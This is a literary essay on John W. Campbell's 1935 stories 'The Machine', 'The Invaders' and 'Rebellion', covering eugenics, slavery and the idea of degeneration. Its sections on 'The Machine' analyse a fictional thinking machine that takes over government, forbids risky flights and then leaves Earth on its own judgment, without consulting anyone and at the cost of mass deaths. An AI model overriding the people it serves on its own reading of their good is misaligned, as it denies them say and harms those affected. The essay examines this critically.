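# John W. Campbell's "The Invaders" (1935) and humanity after the Machine leaves

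## The author, the magazine and the Machine that left

"The Invaders" is a science fiction story that John W. Campbell (1910–1971) published in the American magazine *Astounding Stories* in June 1935, under the pen name Don A. Stuart. An alien people, the Tharoo, conquer a humanity that has grown idle and ignorant, and breed humans to suit themselves. The story is the second in a series of three. The idleness began in the first, "The Machine", in which a thinking machine that has met every human need decides that its care is harming people and leaves the Earth.

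The Machine and the Tharoo are both guardians. A guardian here is a power that provides for people far less capable than itself and makes decisions for them.

### Campbell becomes Don A. Stuart

Campbell studied physics and sold his first stories while still a teenager. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr*, the editor of *Amazing Stories* lost the manuscript of the first one, so readers first encountered him through his second sale, "When the Atoms Failed" (January 1930). In the early 1930s he made his name as the chief rival of E. E. "Doc" Smith in super-science, the branch of the genre in which brilliant inventors fight their way across the galaxy. In his most popular series, about the heroes Arcot, Morey and Wade, the weapons became less believable as the battles grew larger.

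In Project Gutenberg's text of *The Last Evolution*, an earlier Campbell story first published in August 1932, thinking machines do all the work and most people are "quite useless". Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* recounts how, after aliens invade, the machines evolve in a single night and outlive their makers.

Campbell changed his style in November 1934 with *Twilight* (Campbell, 1934), in which a hitchhiker from the year 3059 describes a journey seven million years ahead, to a human race that has lost its drive and curiosity. The same issue carried an instalment of Smith's *The Skylark of Valeron*, and Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* reports that readers noticed the contrast and loved the new story. Campbell had signed it Don A. Stuart, a name based on his wife's maiden name, Dona Stuart. The novelist Isaac Asimov explains in an introduction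 to Campbell's *Cloak of Aesir* (2011), a reissue of a Stuart collection, that readers expected a super-science epic from "John W. Campbell, Jr." and Campbell did not want to confuse them.

*Astounding* started in January 1930 as a magazine of action and adventure. Its first editor, Harry Bates, admits in Rogers's *A Requiem for Astounding* (1964) that he proposed it largely to avoid editing a magazine of historical adventures. By 1935 it belonged to the publisher Street & Smith, sold for 20 cents and had F. Orlin Tremaine as editor. Tremaine wanted stories built on ideas new to the genre, and he labelled some of them "thought-variants". The label is on the contents page of Astounding (1935) for April, alongside the last instalment of *The Mightiest Machine*, a super-science serial under Campbell's own name. Tremaine rejected three sequels to that serial but kept publishing the Stuart stories.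 SF Encyclopedia gives no reason for the rejections, but one would expect them from an editor who had tired of bigger battles.

"The Machine" came out under the name Stuart in the February 1935 issue, on sale from 16 January if the copyright date in Author Wars' *Astounding Stories, February 1935* is right. The same issue had an instalment of Campbell's serial under his own name and, in the letter column, a letter from him under another pen name, Karl van Campen. "The Invaders" followed in the June issue, which has a copyright date of 15 May in Author Wars' *Astounding Stories, June 1935*.

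The readers of that magazine mostly took progress through machines for granted. Looking back in 1951, Campbell said the standard story of the time "proved" the wonders of the super-machine and assumed that mankind would advance only in that way. His story about a machine that "taught laziness", as he put it, departed from that convention. The editor and writer Lester del Rey later remembered the idea as a real novelty, because every reader was wishing for the day when machines would make life easy. It was perhaps a little less new than he remembered, since "The Last Evolution" had depicted useless people three years before. "The Machine" added a machine that looks at the useless people, concludes that it has made them so, and acts on that conclusion.

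Many of the same readers also accepted eugenics, the selective breeding of humans for traits that those in charge want. Eugenics was legally backed in much of the United States, and in 1927 the Supreme Court had upheld Virginia's statute for sterilising people the state judged unfit, in *Buck v. Bell*. In *The Father of Science Fiction*, a review of Campbell's collected stories, Brown doubts that Campbell would have written the series in the same manner after the Second World War, when Nazi racism and genocide had discredited eugenics. "The Machine" contains no selective breeding, but it depends on a related belief that runs through the whole series under the name of degeneration. This is the belief that an easy life makes a people less able over the generations, in both culture and heredity.

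### What happens in "The Machine"

The fullest account of the plot comes from mporcius (2021), a blogger who read the three stories in scans of the original magazines. The story opens early in the 22nd century. Since the 1950s the Machine has supplied all the food, kept the weather warm and kept everything running. Nearly everyone spends their time lounging naked or playing games, and most of them are not especially happy. A few have taken up pre-Machine activities as hobbies, such as growing food in soil and reading old books and technical plans.

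Tal Mason, the main character, is one of these hobbyists. He has just finished building a 1940s aeroplane and refining the fuel for it. The Machine has forbidden anyone to fly in such planes because they are dangerous and it already provides air cars that fly themselves in perfect safety.

Then the air cars, food dispensers and televisors (the story's version of television) stop working all over the world. The Machine announces that it is leaving and explains why by telling its own history.

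Thousands of years earlier, on a distant planet, a people much like humans built the Machine and ordered it to improve life for people. It obeyed in the most direct way it could, by taking over the work, then the economy and the government, until its builders had no problems left to solve for themselves. Over many generations they forgot what their ancestors had known, became superstitious and began to worship the Machine as a god.

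The Machine then had to ask whether it was doing what its builders had told it to do. Every individual had food, safety and comfort, so by that measure it had carried out the order. But the Machine judged its help by the life of the race over generations, and saw that it had made things worse, since each generation could do less than the last. More of the same help would add to the harm. The builders' descendants had to relearn how to run their own lives, and they would not do so while the Machine did everything for them. So it left, and it could regard leaving as obedience to the original order.

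The Machine came to Earth in the 1950s and, as it had before, ended disease and vermin and took charge of government and the economy. After about a century and a half, it sees the same ignorance setting in, draws the same conclusion and leaves. In a farewell speech meant to encourage its listeners, it tells them that many individuals will die but the race will survive, and that there are hobbyists who know how to grow food. It then sets off to look for people on another planet to help.

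Brown has the Machine turn itself off, which does not fit with this departure. The difference matters because a Machine that goes looking for another planet is likely to repeat the damage there, which it could not do if it had shut itself down.

After the Machine leaves, people on Earth have no food waiting for them and feel cold at night for the first time in their lives. Most turn to violence, and the story includes scenes of cannibalism and human sacrifice. Mason and a minority of self-taught people escape to a northern city that its inhabitants had abandoned in the 20th century, after the Machine came. They repair what they can of the old technology, build a self-supporting community, and fight off raiders who come up from the south to seize women.

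Campbell continues the story for a few generations after the competent people win. The southern raiders mostly die out, and the descendants of Mason's settlers, now hardy farmers, gradually move south into the empty country, where the climate is mild and food grows wild on the trees. They stop working and eventually stop thinking much. They begin to worship the memory of the Machine, which they call "Gaht". mporcius found this an odd ending and wondered whether all of Mason's intelligence and industry had been for nothing.

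### The Machine's conduct

The Machine's arrival on Earth is the hardest thing to defend. By the 1950s it had already provided everything for one people, watched the result over many generations and judged it a failure. It then did the same for another. In mporcius's retelling, the Machine doesn't explain this, although its farewell is otherwise candid. The builders' order partly explains it. A machine built to improve life for people would look for others once it had none, and the humans of the 1950s had diseases it could cure. But it could have cured the diseases and left. The order did not require it to take over the government and the economy as well, and its own experience was a reason not to.

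A kinder reading is that the Machine had learned to leave sooner. Its builders' descendants had sunk into worship before it acted, whereas on Earth it left while some people could still plant a field. On this view, its policy was to help, watch for signs of decline, and leave before the last of the skill had gone. Its response to Mason's aeroplane counts against this reading. A guardian that understood the value of difficulty would have had good reason to let Mason fly, or even to put more obstacles in his way. The Machine forbade the flight because Mason might get hurt, and then, in its last speech, counted on people with hobbies like his to carry the race through. It kept protecting individuals from danger until the day it left. The better explanation is probably that the earlier failure helps Campbell tell the story, because the Machine can set out the whole argument in a speech and he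 doesn't need centuries of plot to prove it.

The Machine also does not explain in that account why it leaves all at once. One argument for leaving suddenly is that people who have never had to work might not begin while the food dispensers still ran two days a week. They would more likely wait, or plead for a third day. The Machine would also have to plan a slow withdrawal and set the rations, so it would in effect continue to govern until the withdrawal ended.

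Still, the case for leaving in stages looks stronger, and most of the evidence for it is in the story. Crops take months to grow and a person can starve in weeks, so a population that loses all its food on one day cannot save itself by farming, however willing it is to learn. The Machine had the means to teach. It could reach everyone at once, as the farewell shows, and it had working examples in the hobbyists, who had recovered lost skills from old books within a single lifetime. Their success also shows that what people had lost in a century and a half was mostly knowledge and habit, which teaching can restore. The Machine could have given ten years' notice, provided seed, tools and lessons, and announced a date when the dispensers would close for good. This would have kept the necessity that the Machine wanted and saved a great many of those who died. The plan might have failed, since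 people do ignore distant deadlines, but the Machine could then have left anyway, and more people would have known how to farm.

The Machine's abrupt exit makes more sense as an expression of Campbell's beliefs. According to Asimov's introduction, Campbell was convinced that humans degenerate when life is too easy, and that even the worst disasters were worth having if they could "weed out the weak" and drive the strong upward. On this view, the famine does some of the weeding, because it determines who survives to have children. Brown calls the few who remain "machine-picked survivors", whereas in mporcius's account they seem to survive because they had already learned something useful. If Brown is right, the Machine chose which people would found the next society and abandoned the others, which makes its departure more like the Tharoo's breeding programme than it first appears.

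The Machine's whole defence depends on its choice to judge its departure by the effect on the race rather than on each person. Its builders had asked it to improve life for people, and the Machine decided what this meant. The departure was a catastrophe for those who starved or were killed by their neighbours, but by the Machine's standard their deaths matter only if too few people survive to carry on the race. The standard also gives the living no say, and the Machine asked nobody. It left so that people would govern themselves again, but leaving was the largest decision it ever made for them.

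"The race" could mean something less mystical, namely all the people who will live later. They will far outnumber the people alive when the Machine leaves, and if its departure gives them fuller lives, their gain might outweigh even a famine. This is the Machine's best argument, and a respectable one. But it justifies certain and immediate deaths by forecasting a benefit that is generations away and depends on what the survivors' great-grandchildren choose to do.

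By the story's own account, the Machine's departure fails to help humanity for long. The Machine was right that the race would survive. If its aim was a people able to run their own lives, it got one for a few generations, but then the settlers' descendants found warm country with fruit on the trees and declined without a guardian. They even took up worship, which on the first planet had grown up around a working Machine. On Campbell's theory, then, ease caused the decline, and removing the Machine was not enough because people could find ease elsewhere. The Machine may even have left some of that ease behind. If the disease and vermin it wiped out stayed gone, Earth was easier to live on when it left than when it arrived. When the Tharoo land three thousand years after its departure, they find a garden where nobody worries about anything.

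## "The Invaders": humanity conquered and bred

The people the Tharoo find on Earth still live in the safety the Machine left behind and need no skill to survive. Variety SF's *John Campbell's "The Invaders" (short story) & "Rebellion" (novelette)* (2012) likens them to the Eloi, the idle, childlike humans of the far future in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895).

"The Invaders" was the cover story of the June 1935 *Astounding* and runs to about fourteen pages. An italicised note at its head sets it three thousand years after the Machine left, which puts the landing at around the year 5100 and allows for about 120 generations of decline. mporcius glanced through the text in *The Best of John W. Campbell* (1976) and did not see the note there. Without it, a reader of that collection could misjudge the gap, because "The Machine", which they have just finished, ends only a few generations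 after the departure.

Campbell's 1952 collection *Cloak of Aesir* prints the three stories together as "The story of the machine", and mporcius doubts that anyone has reprinted "The Invaders" without the other two. Variety SF finds the link to "The Machine" marginal, and thinks that "The Invaders" and "Rebellion" are one long story that the magazine had to split. Campbell, however, recalled in 1951 that he had written all three as a series called The Teachers, with the Machine as the first teacher and the invaders as the second.

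### What happens in the story

Jan and Meg, two lovers, are resting beside a stream when a spaceship lands. Its three-eyed crew, the Tharoo, seize them along with many other people. The Tharoo dissect Meg while Jan watches, a scene shown on the magazine's cover. He cannot stop them and does not understand the enormity of what they are doing.

The Tharoo enslave humans, force them to do hard work and decide who will have children with whom. Jan is tall and strong but stupid, so they pair him with Wan, one of the few intelligent humans left. When humans have little interest in their assigned partners, the Tharoo use drugs to trick them into sex.

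All this happens in the first chapter, which Campbell tells from the human side. The second chapter is a report by the leader of the alien expedition. The leader has seen that humans were once a great people, and believes that they degenerated because life was too easy and that hard work and selective breeding will make them great again. Campbell compares the task to finding and reassembling the pieces of something that has come apart.

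In the brief third chapter Jan grows too old to work or to breed, and the Tharoo kill him.

A few short chapters then cover several centuries. The head of the breeding programme, who came on the first ship and was fond of humans, grows old and dies. The successor introduces more radical and invasive methods, and the Tharoo learn to breed strains of humans for whatever traits they want, such as strength for labour and guard duty or intelligence for research. Eventually one of the intelligent strains shows signs of independence. The story ends with the head of the eugenics agency ordering an end to the strain and having its living members killed.

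The dates are hard to reconcile. mporcius counts several centuries in these last chapters, but "Rebellion" opens three thousand years after the landing and puts the killing of the strain only fifty years earlier. Either Campbell meant the closing chapters to cover nearly all of Tharoo rule, or he lost track of the dates between the June and August stories.

Summaries of the story also disagree about the humans. Rogers writes that mankind had "sunk to savagery" by the time the Tharoo enslaved it, which doesn't fit well with the couple lying by a stream. He may have been thinking of the raiders in "The Machine", although few of them were left by the end of that story. Or he may have meant savagery in the old sense of life without farming or metals, which would include people who live on wild fruit. The difference affects how one judges the conquest. If people had still been killing and eating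 one another, the Tharoo would at least have stopped it. Both of the more detailed summaries, by mporcius and Variety SF, describe a placid people in a garden, and in that case the Tharoo brought the violence with them.

### From Jan's side to the leader's

Readers in 1935 saw alien invaders as the ones "everyone has to fight to the last man", as Campbell later put it. The first chapter meets their expectations. Because Jan understands so little, readers see the dissection, the forced labour and the drugging without being given any reason for them.

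The leader's report supplies a reason. A reader who has just been horrified may now wonder whether Jan's view was as limited as that of a dog on a vet's table, which sees only strangers and a knife. This doubt comes more easily because the reader has more in common with the leader than with Jan. The reader and the leader can both read and plan, and they know what humans used to be, whereas Jan does not know that his people ever built anything.

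The reader can check only part of the leader's report. "The Machine" confirms that humans once had a technical civilisation. But the claim that the Tharoo are breeding humans for the humans' own good rests on the leader's word, and no human in the garden knows enough to dispute it. The leader is accounting for an expedition that has cut up one of the natives and enslaved the rest, and would have good reason to describe it as a rescue.

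Campbell uses Jan's death to test how far the reader will go along with the explanation, then seems to withdraw it in the last chapters. mporcius was surprised that aliens who had been helping humanity suddenly behaved like tyrants, and suggests two possible reasons. Campbell may have been arguing an outrageous position to start a debate, a habit he called "shaking 'em up", according to the critic Barry Malzberg. Or he may have wanted a nuanced picture of imperialism, with rulers who have different motives and policies that have unplanned effects.

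The picture of imperialism fits the plot better. The fond breeder and the harsh successor hold the same office, with the same power over the same people. The only change for the humans is the character of an official they did not choose and cannot remove. The fond breeder left them no protection that could outlast the breeder's own time in office. The fond breeder's period is also hard to call gentle, since it included Meg's dissection and the drugs.

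### Could the breeding work?

In the leader's report, the plan to repair the human stock by breeding is much easier to defend than the theory that ease ruined it.

Breeders of livestock estimate what they will gain by choosing parents with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

Here S, the parents' advantage, is how far the chosen parents' average is above the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on to their children. R, the gain, is how far the children's average is above the average of their parents' whole generation.

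Suppose the Tharoo want stronger labourers. All the figures here are illustrative. Let h² be 0.4, and let the chosen parents average one standard deviation above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how spread out a trait is. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Then

R = 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 standard deviations per generation.

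This would not take very strict selection, because parents drawn from the strongest 38 per cent of the population would have that advantage. If the heritability and the spread stayed the same, ten generations would add 4 standard deviations. At 25 years to a generation, the average labourer after 250 years would be as strong as only about one person in 30,000 was at the start.

Real gains usually slow down because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and breeding from only a few families causes harmful inbreeding. But the Tharoo control every pairing and could select much more strictly. If they bred only from the strongest 5 per cent, the gain would begin at about 0.8 standard deviations per generation. Distinct strains of labourers and researchers are therefore plausible within a few centuries, and even more so if the Tharoo had nearly three thousand years.

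Pairing Jan with Wan brings Jan's strength and Wan's intelligence into one family, so that later generations can have both. This is what the leader means by putting the pieces back together. The Tharoo would get more intelligence by pairing Wan with somebody intelligent. For a single couple, S is the average of the two parents' advantages. If Wan is two standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and Jan is one below it, S is half a standard deviation, and their children would be expected to be only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean.

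The plan's success does not support the theory about the past. A breeder can raise an average from any starting point, so breeding strong labourers and clever researchers would not show that the human average had ever fallen.

The equation also doesn't imply that an easy life by itself lowers ability. In a garden where everyone eats and nobody has to be clever, clever and stupid people might well raise equal numbers of children. S for intelligence would then be zero, so R would be zero and the average wouldn't change. Selection lowers the average only if S is negative, which means that less intelligent people have more surviving children than the rest.

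Campbell could have made a better argument from mutation. New mutations that affect a complicated organ like the brain are more likely to do slight harm than good, and natural selection removes them only if the people who carry them leave fewer descendants. If intelligence no longer matters to survival, the damage can build up. If it lowers average intelligence by 0.01 standard deviations a generation (again an illustrative figure), the average would fall by 1.2 standard deviations over the 120 generations between the Machine's departure and the landing, enough for anyone to notice. But it would fall by only a few hundredths over the few generations in which the settlers' descendants give up work and thought at the end of "The Machine", so something other than heredity must explain that change.

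The obvious candidate is a loss of knowledge and habit, which Mason and the other hobbyists had made up for by reading old books. The Tharoo controlled the whole population and could have found out whether this or heredity was the cause by giving some garden infants a full education and seeing whether they could master what their ancestors had built. Instead they introduced hard work and selective breeding at the same time, so any improvement in later generations might have come from either. Campbell was free to stipulate that his humans had declined by heredity, but that gives no reason to think that ease has this effect on real people.

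### "The Escape" and Campbell's views on slavery

A month before "The Invaders", *Astounding* ran another Stuart story about people whose mates are chosen for them, in this case by other humans. In "The Escape" (May 1935), a genetics board has assigned a girl to a man she does not want, and she runs away with the boy she loves. The board catches them and has her psychologically conditioned until she loves the "right" man. Rogers reports that Campbell wrote it after being dared to write a love story within science fiction. Campbell himself said that he had been arguing with an author of love stories, and that he enjoyed asking whether it matters if true love does not run smoothly.

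The question is more unsettling than his light tone suggests. After the conditioning the girl does love her husband and has no complaint, but the board produced the feeling that would now count as her consent. The Tharoo use drugs to do something similar, though more crudely, to the couples they pair. In both stories whoever controls the breeding also controls what people want, so people's apparent willingness tells us very little about whether the arrangement is good for them.

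"The Escape" also makes it harder to read the breeding in "The Invaders" as a sign that the aliens are wicked. Campbell had just written about a human society that did much the same, and he looked back on the story as fun.

His later views on slavery suggest the same thing. SF Encyclopedia's *Social Darwinism*, on the idea that societies advance through a struggle for existence, mentions his "variously argued defences" of slavery as an institution. These defences inspired some of the odder fiction in *Analog* (formerly *Astounding*), including Lloyd Biggle Jr's *The World Menders* (1971). Black Gate's *John W. Campbell was a Racist and a Loon* mentions an editorial in which he suggested that black people preferred to be slaves, and judges his racism more virulent than was normal at the time. *Analog* itself published *A Statement from the Editor* (2019) on The Astounding Analog Companion,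 about the award for new writers named after Campbell. It calls his editorials and opinions on race and slavery provocative.

Campbell was only 24 when he wrote "The Invaders", and he wrote those editorials after he became editor, so they can't establish what he believed in 1935. They do show that he later made the leader's argument, that a people may be better off under masters, in his own voice and about real people. Defenders of American slavery before the Civil War had already claimed that slavery improved and cared for the enslaved, and they too relied on the masters' account of how the enslaved were doing.

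However, several points count against reading the story as a simple defence of slavery. SF Encyclopedia calls Campbell a notorious human chauvinist, and such a man is unlikely to have wanted aliens to rule humans permanently. It also records his opinion that mankind needs an external enemy, real or imaginary, to keep it competing. On that view, the Tharoo's harsh treatment could benefit humans, whether or not the Tharoo intended it to. mporcius thinks Campbell neither condemns nor endorses his characters, but presents people from a very different world for the reader to consider.

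### Who benefits

Campbell's intentions do not settle whether the Tharoo are restoring humanity or using it. Their conduct is better evidence.

The Tharoo have some claim to be humanity's restorers, but the evidence for it would fit owners equally well. People in the garden knew almost nothing, and after some centuries of Tharoo rule a few humans are doing research. If ability is worth having for its own sake, humanity has gained. The Tharoo also pass the test that the Machine applied to itself, since humanity survives and can do more with each generation. But a farmer could claim as much for cattle, which are numerous and safe from wolves, and which give more milk than their ancestors did. Variety SF describes the humans in these terms, as animals that the aliens domesticate and breed.

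The killing of Jan is more informative because it did nothing to repair the race. He had already stopped breeding, so his death could not change the heredity of anyone born afterwards. The Tharoo killed him because he was too old to be useful, and his death spared them the upkeep of a man who no longer worked. He doesn't seem to have had a say, though the Tharoo might have thought the killing merciful, and mporcius calls it "euthanizing".

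The strains also count against the leader's account. Jan and Wan's pairing combined strength and intelligence, but the later programme separates them again, breeding strength into the labourers and guards and intelligence into the researchers. That would be a poor way to rebuild the kind of people who had once run their own civilisation. It makes good sense if the aim was a workforce, because the Tharoo needed labour, security and research, and they bred a kind of human for each.

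The Tharoo also killed every member of a clever strain that had begun to show independence, which removed from the human stock whatever heredity had made its members independent. A restorer should have welcomed this strain, because people who think for themselves are what the garden had lacked and what humanity would need to manage without masters. The Tharoo could reply that it was too early, and that half-trained humans would only ruin themselves again. But someone who honestly believed this might have held the strain back, or watched it while its members learned more. They would also have had some idea of what humans must be able to do before they could be free, and the Tharoo never set such a condition.

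## "Rebellion": how the bred humans free themselves

"Rebellion" came out in the August 1935 *Astounding*, two months after "The Invaders". It opens after the Tharoo have ruled the Earth for three thousand years. They have bred humans into many types, each fitted for one kind of job and all honest and obedient. Because no human has lied or kept a secret for centuries, the Tharoo see no risk in giving humans high positions. Even the managing director of the eugenics department, Bar-73-R32, is human.

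### Bar-73-R32's lie

Bar-73-R32 accepts the social order he was born into, but he wants the Earth's economy and technology to advance faster, so he considers breeding more intelligent people who are capable of original thought. He finds in the department's records that somebody tried this fifty years before, and that the Tharoo quickly destroyed the new strain. He learns from this that the breeding can work and that the Tharoo will stop it if they find out.

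He goes ahead without telling the Tharoo. He withholds information from them, gives them false reports, and trains a successor who is cleverer and more inventive than he is. He is the first human to lie in thirty centuries, and he does it to give his masters better servants. Like the Machine, which decided for itself what its builders' order meant, he decides for himself what would be good for the Tharoo's world.

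Variety SF's summary gives the lie a different origin, an accidental mutation that gives one human back the ability to lie. That human happens to be in a position to forge the breeding records. If so, the Tharoo were relying on an inability to lie that was likely to fail sooner or later. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 humans are born each year and that one birth in a million brings such a mutation. A human able to lie would then be born every ten years on average, or about three hundred over the whole of Tharoo rule. Most would haul loads or stand guard and have little important to lie about. The Tharoo's mistake was to let humans run the office that decided which humans were born, because a single liar there could breed more.

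The earlier strain had shown its independence openly, and presumably couldn't have hidden it, since its members came from a people who did not lie. Human honesty had protected the Tharoo better than obedience had, because the Tharoo could find and kill disobedient humans who told the truth but could not detect one who seemed as obedient as everyone else.

Bar-73-R32 wanted humans to have initiative only so that they would work better. But to improve how things are done, people have to ask whether the present way is best, and on this Earth the present way includes Tharoo rule. The people he bred want to rule themselves and drive the Tharoo off the planet. It is impossible to tell how much of this comes from heredity, because he also taught them to value independence.

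### The shield and the surrender

Within a few generations the secret programme produces a small elite with photographic memories and the power to hypnotise, stun or kill with their minds. Selection could make people much cleverer in that time. At the fastest rate the breeder's equation gave for the Tharoo's programme, four generations would raise average intelligence by about three standard deviations. But selection works only on differences that already exist, so it could not produce the power to kill by thought, which nobody on Earth had.

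In 1935 the mental powers may have seemed scientifically plausible. According to SF Encyclopedia, Campbell probably learned of J. B. Rhine's early experiments in parapsychology (the study of supposed powers such as telepathy) while studying at Duke University. He returned to the subject as an editor.

The elite apply their intelligence to research, recovering much of what humans once knew about their history and technology and learning about the Tharoo. They copy and improve the Tharoo's ray projectors and build a secret base under a city. There they spend about three years working out the principles of the antigravity that the Machine had used six thousand years earlier and developing a force field that the Tharoo's ray guns cannot penetrate. The Tharoo discover the base and try to crush the rebellion, but fail completely. They surrender and accept exile to Venus.

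In his introduction to Campbell's stories, Asimov objects to Campbell's view that humans would fight to the last individual rather than surrender, since quick surrenders are far more common in history. This series is closer to Asimov's view than to Campbell's ideal. The people of the garden submitted, and their descendants served for three thousand years. The Tharoo also give up once their guns fail.

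The rebels let the Tharoo live, although the Tharoo had wiped out the independent strain. This is a risk, because the Tharoo remain on a neighbouring planet and have crossed space to conquer the Earth before. Campbell may not have minded, since he thought mankind needs an external enemy to keep it competing.

### How the Tharoo came to depend on humans

Campbell intended the story as a reversal. He wrote in 1951 that while the Tharoo were teaching humans what they had forgotten, humans were teaching the Tharoo "precisely the same lesson the Machine had taught Man".

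The eugenics department is the best evidence that the Tharoo, by handing over their work, lost the knowledge they needed to tell whether anyone was deceiving them. In "The Invaders" a Tharoo heads the department and orders the destruction of the independent strain. By the time of "Rebellion" a human manages it, and the Tharoo rely mainly on his reports for what they know about the strains. The Machine's wards forgot how to grow food for much the same reason, since the Machine had always supplied it.

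The Tharoo probably failed to catch Bar-73-R32 because they had stopped doing the checking themselves. Ease is unlikely to have damaged their heredity, since they had caught the earlier strain only fifty years before he found the record, far too short a time for an easy life to have bred less able Tharoo. They could have guarded against him with little effort. A few Tharoo inspectors who compared the breeding records with the living people might have caught him, and so might a second human office that reported separately, as long as its members were still honest.

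The Tharoo stop resembling the people the Machine left behind once the fighting starts. Those people had no food, no heat and no idea what to do when the Machine left. The Tharoo still have their weapons and still want to rule. They find a hidden base and attack it, which the idle people of the garden could hardly have done, and they lose because the rebels have better physics. The Tharoo's dependence on humans would not have freed anyone by itself. If the director of the eugenics department had been honest, the Tharoo might have gone on relying on humans for another three thousand years.

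The Machine was always far more capable than its wards, and it left because it believed that would be good for them. The humans under the Tharoo began weaker than their masters, became more capable because the Tharoo bred them for it, and rebelled for their own sake. The Machine's wards had no way to make it stay, whereas the Tharoo held their servants by force and could have kept them by continuing to watch them.

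On Venus the Tharoo will have no human servants, and if Campbell's theory of degeneration is right, the hardship of exile should do them good. In that case the rebels have done for the Tharoo roughly what the Machine did for humanity, though the rebels did not intend to help.

### The humans whom nobody bred for intelligence

The rebels win by using the Tharoo's own method, selective breeding. Bar-73-R32 holds the department's power to decide who has children with whom, and he uses it for his own purpose. The first couples he pairs can hardly know that purpose, because they never lie and would tell the Tharoo if asked.

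The best defence of what the rebels did is that they seem to have had no other route to freedom. A popular uprising was impossible because any labourer might give it away, without malice, by answering a question truthfully. The movement therefore had to be small and secret, and its members had to be able to deceive. The only open attempt at independence had ended with the death of everyone in the strain.

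But the defence stops working when the Tharoo leave. The elite then share the Earth with a much larger number of people whom the Tharoo bred to be strong, honest and obedient. These people have no practice in disobeying, and the elite can hypnotise them or kill them by thought. The labourers and guards are therefore less able to resist their new masters than their old ones. The Tharoo had to drug unwilling couples to make them mate, but the elite would not need drugs.

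The elite could try to raise the other types by selective breeding, but that would mean keeping the eugenics department and telling people whom to have children with. They could instead close it and let everyone choose. The difficulty is that free choice might end the elite. Suppose they are 1 per cent of the population and their heredity puts them four standard deviations above everyone else in intelligence (again, illustrative figures). If all the types intermarried until they had mixed completely, the average would be

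0.01 × 4 = 0.04 standard deviations

above that of the ordinary types, a difference too small to notice. The elite could preserve their powers by marrying only one another, and nobody would have to force them to. They would then remain a separate people, much more capable than the rest and probably in charge.

Black Gate's *Classic SF from One of the Twentieth Century's Great Masters*, a review of Campbell's collected stories, finds that "The Invaders" seems to present eugenics positively but backs away from this at the end. "Rebellion" presents it positively again. The breeding succeeds, the people it produces are admirable, and their victory is the happy ending. Campbell seems to object to the Tharoo's control of human breeding but not to the breeding itself. "The Machine" followed its winners for several generations and showed their descendants becoming idle and superstitious. "Rebellion"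 ends with the Tharoo's exile, so Campbell doesn't have to show who governs afterwards or what becomes of the labourers.

Campbell wrote about a different kind of resistance in "Out of Night" (October 1937), in which an underground movement fights the Sarn, aliens who have ruled the Earth for four thousand years. As Rogers describes it, the movement's weapon is Aesir, a huge black figure shaped like a man. A human leader tells the Sarn ruler that Aesir contains the will and thought of everyone who has ever lived on Earth, but it is actually an electronic device built by the movement's technicians. The technicians are an elite too, but they need no breeding programme, and they at least claim to act in everybody's name.

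### One story or three?

Variety SF considers "The Invaders" and "Rebellion" one long story, with good reason. They share the same conquerors and breeding programme, and the strain that the Tharoo kill at the end of "The Invaders" is the one Bar-73-R32 reads about in "Rebellion". The Machine matters much less to the plot of "Rebellion". Its antigravity helps the rebels, but another invention could have taken its place. Campbell used a different one in "Frictional Losses" (1936), in which an old tinkerer saves the Earth from invaders with a device that destroys friction.

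Rogers supports this view without arguing for it. He writes that "Out of Night" returns to the basic theme of the "Machine" series, by which he evidently means human resistance to alien rulers. That describes "Rebellion" well, but "The Machine" has no aliens to resist.

Publishing constraints are a weaker explanation for why Campbell split the story. Margins' *Astounding Stories, August 1935*, a listing of the issue's contents, has "Rebellion" starting on page 64 and the next story on page 86, so "Rebellion" took up about 22 pages. Adding the roughly 14 pages of "The Invaders" would have made a single story of about 36 pages. The same issue opened with Jack Williamson's novella "The Galactic Circle", which ran to about 35. It also carried the fourth of five parts of a serial by John Taine, so Tremaine could have printed a longer work in instalments under one title. He may have had some other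 reason to want two stories, but length alone didn't require the split.

The two halves disagree about when the Tharoo killed the independent strain, which is further evidence against a single manuscript. A writer with both halves in front of him would probably have noticed the mistake. It is easier to make if he wrote or revised the two stories separately.

Campbell said he wrote all three stories as a series, but he said so sixteen years later, in his introduction to a book that presented them together. The book's title pages number them as Parts I, II and III, and NESFA Press also describes them as a complete series. A publisher has an obvious reason to present three old magazine stories as a single work, so the book can't prove what Campbell had planned in 1935. The magazine is better evidence, because the note at the head of "The Invaders" in June 1935 dated the story from the Machine's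 departure. The connection was therefore in print before "Rebellion" appeared and long before the collection.

The reprints suggest that the first and last stories in the series can each stand alone. Anthologists reprinted "The Machine" by itself in 1946 and 1973, and "Rebellion" by itself in 1974, in both an American and a German anthology. "The Invaders" would be harder to read alone, because it begins with helpless people whose condition "The Machine" explains, and it ends before the breeding has its main result.

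Variety SF is right that the plots of "The Invaders" and "Rebellion" are more closely connected to each other than to "The Machine". But the reversal in "Rebellion" depends on all three stories. A reader who had not read "The Machine" could follow how the Tharoo lost the Earth, but would have no reason to see that capable servants had made them careless, just as the Machine had made humans careless before them.

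## What the series shows about dependence on a guardian

Campbell thought the lesson of "The Machine" applied to more than machines. In his 1951 introduction to *Cloak of Aesir*, he described robots and Martians as human beings in fancy dress, like the animals in Aesop's fables. He expected readers to easily accept a Machine that answers all prayers, and to consider the consequences, because their age had "somewhat deified the machine". He asked whether any being that answered everything wouldn't have the same effect. In his view, nothing was more stultifying than a companion "who has all the answers—and gives them to you".

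By this reasoning, giving people answers too freely is what harms them, so someone who knew everything could avoid doing harm by staying silent or making people work for each answer. This explanation fits the Machine, which did its wards' work and left them no reason to learn it. It fits the end of "The Machine" less well, because nobody was giving the settlers' descendants answers when they sank into idleness.

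Campbell called the series The Teachers, and in it the invaders were "the remaking of Man". The last part, which he first thought of as The Rebels, repeats the Machine's lesson "with slightly different consequences". This time the Tharoo are the dependent people.

### The three cases compared

| | Humans under the Machine | Humans under the Tharoo | The Tharoo with human servants |
|---|---|---|---|
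| Who chose the arrangement | The Machine, when it came in the 1950s | The Tharoo, by conquest | The Tharoo, by promoting humans they trusted |
| What ability went | Growing food, keeping warm, running a government | Lying, keeping secrets, disobeying | Checking what their human officials told them |
| What ended it | The Machine's decision to leave | A revolt by an elite that a human official began breeding in secret | The same revolt |
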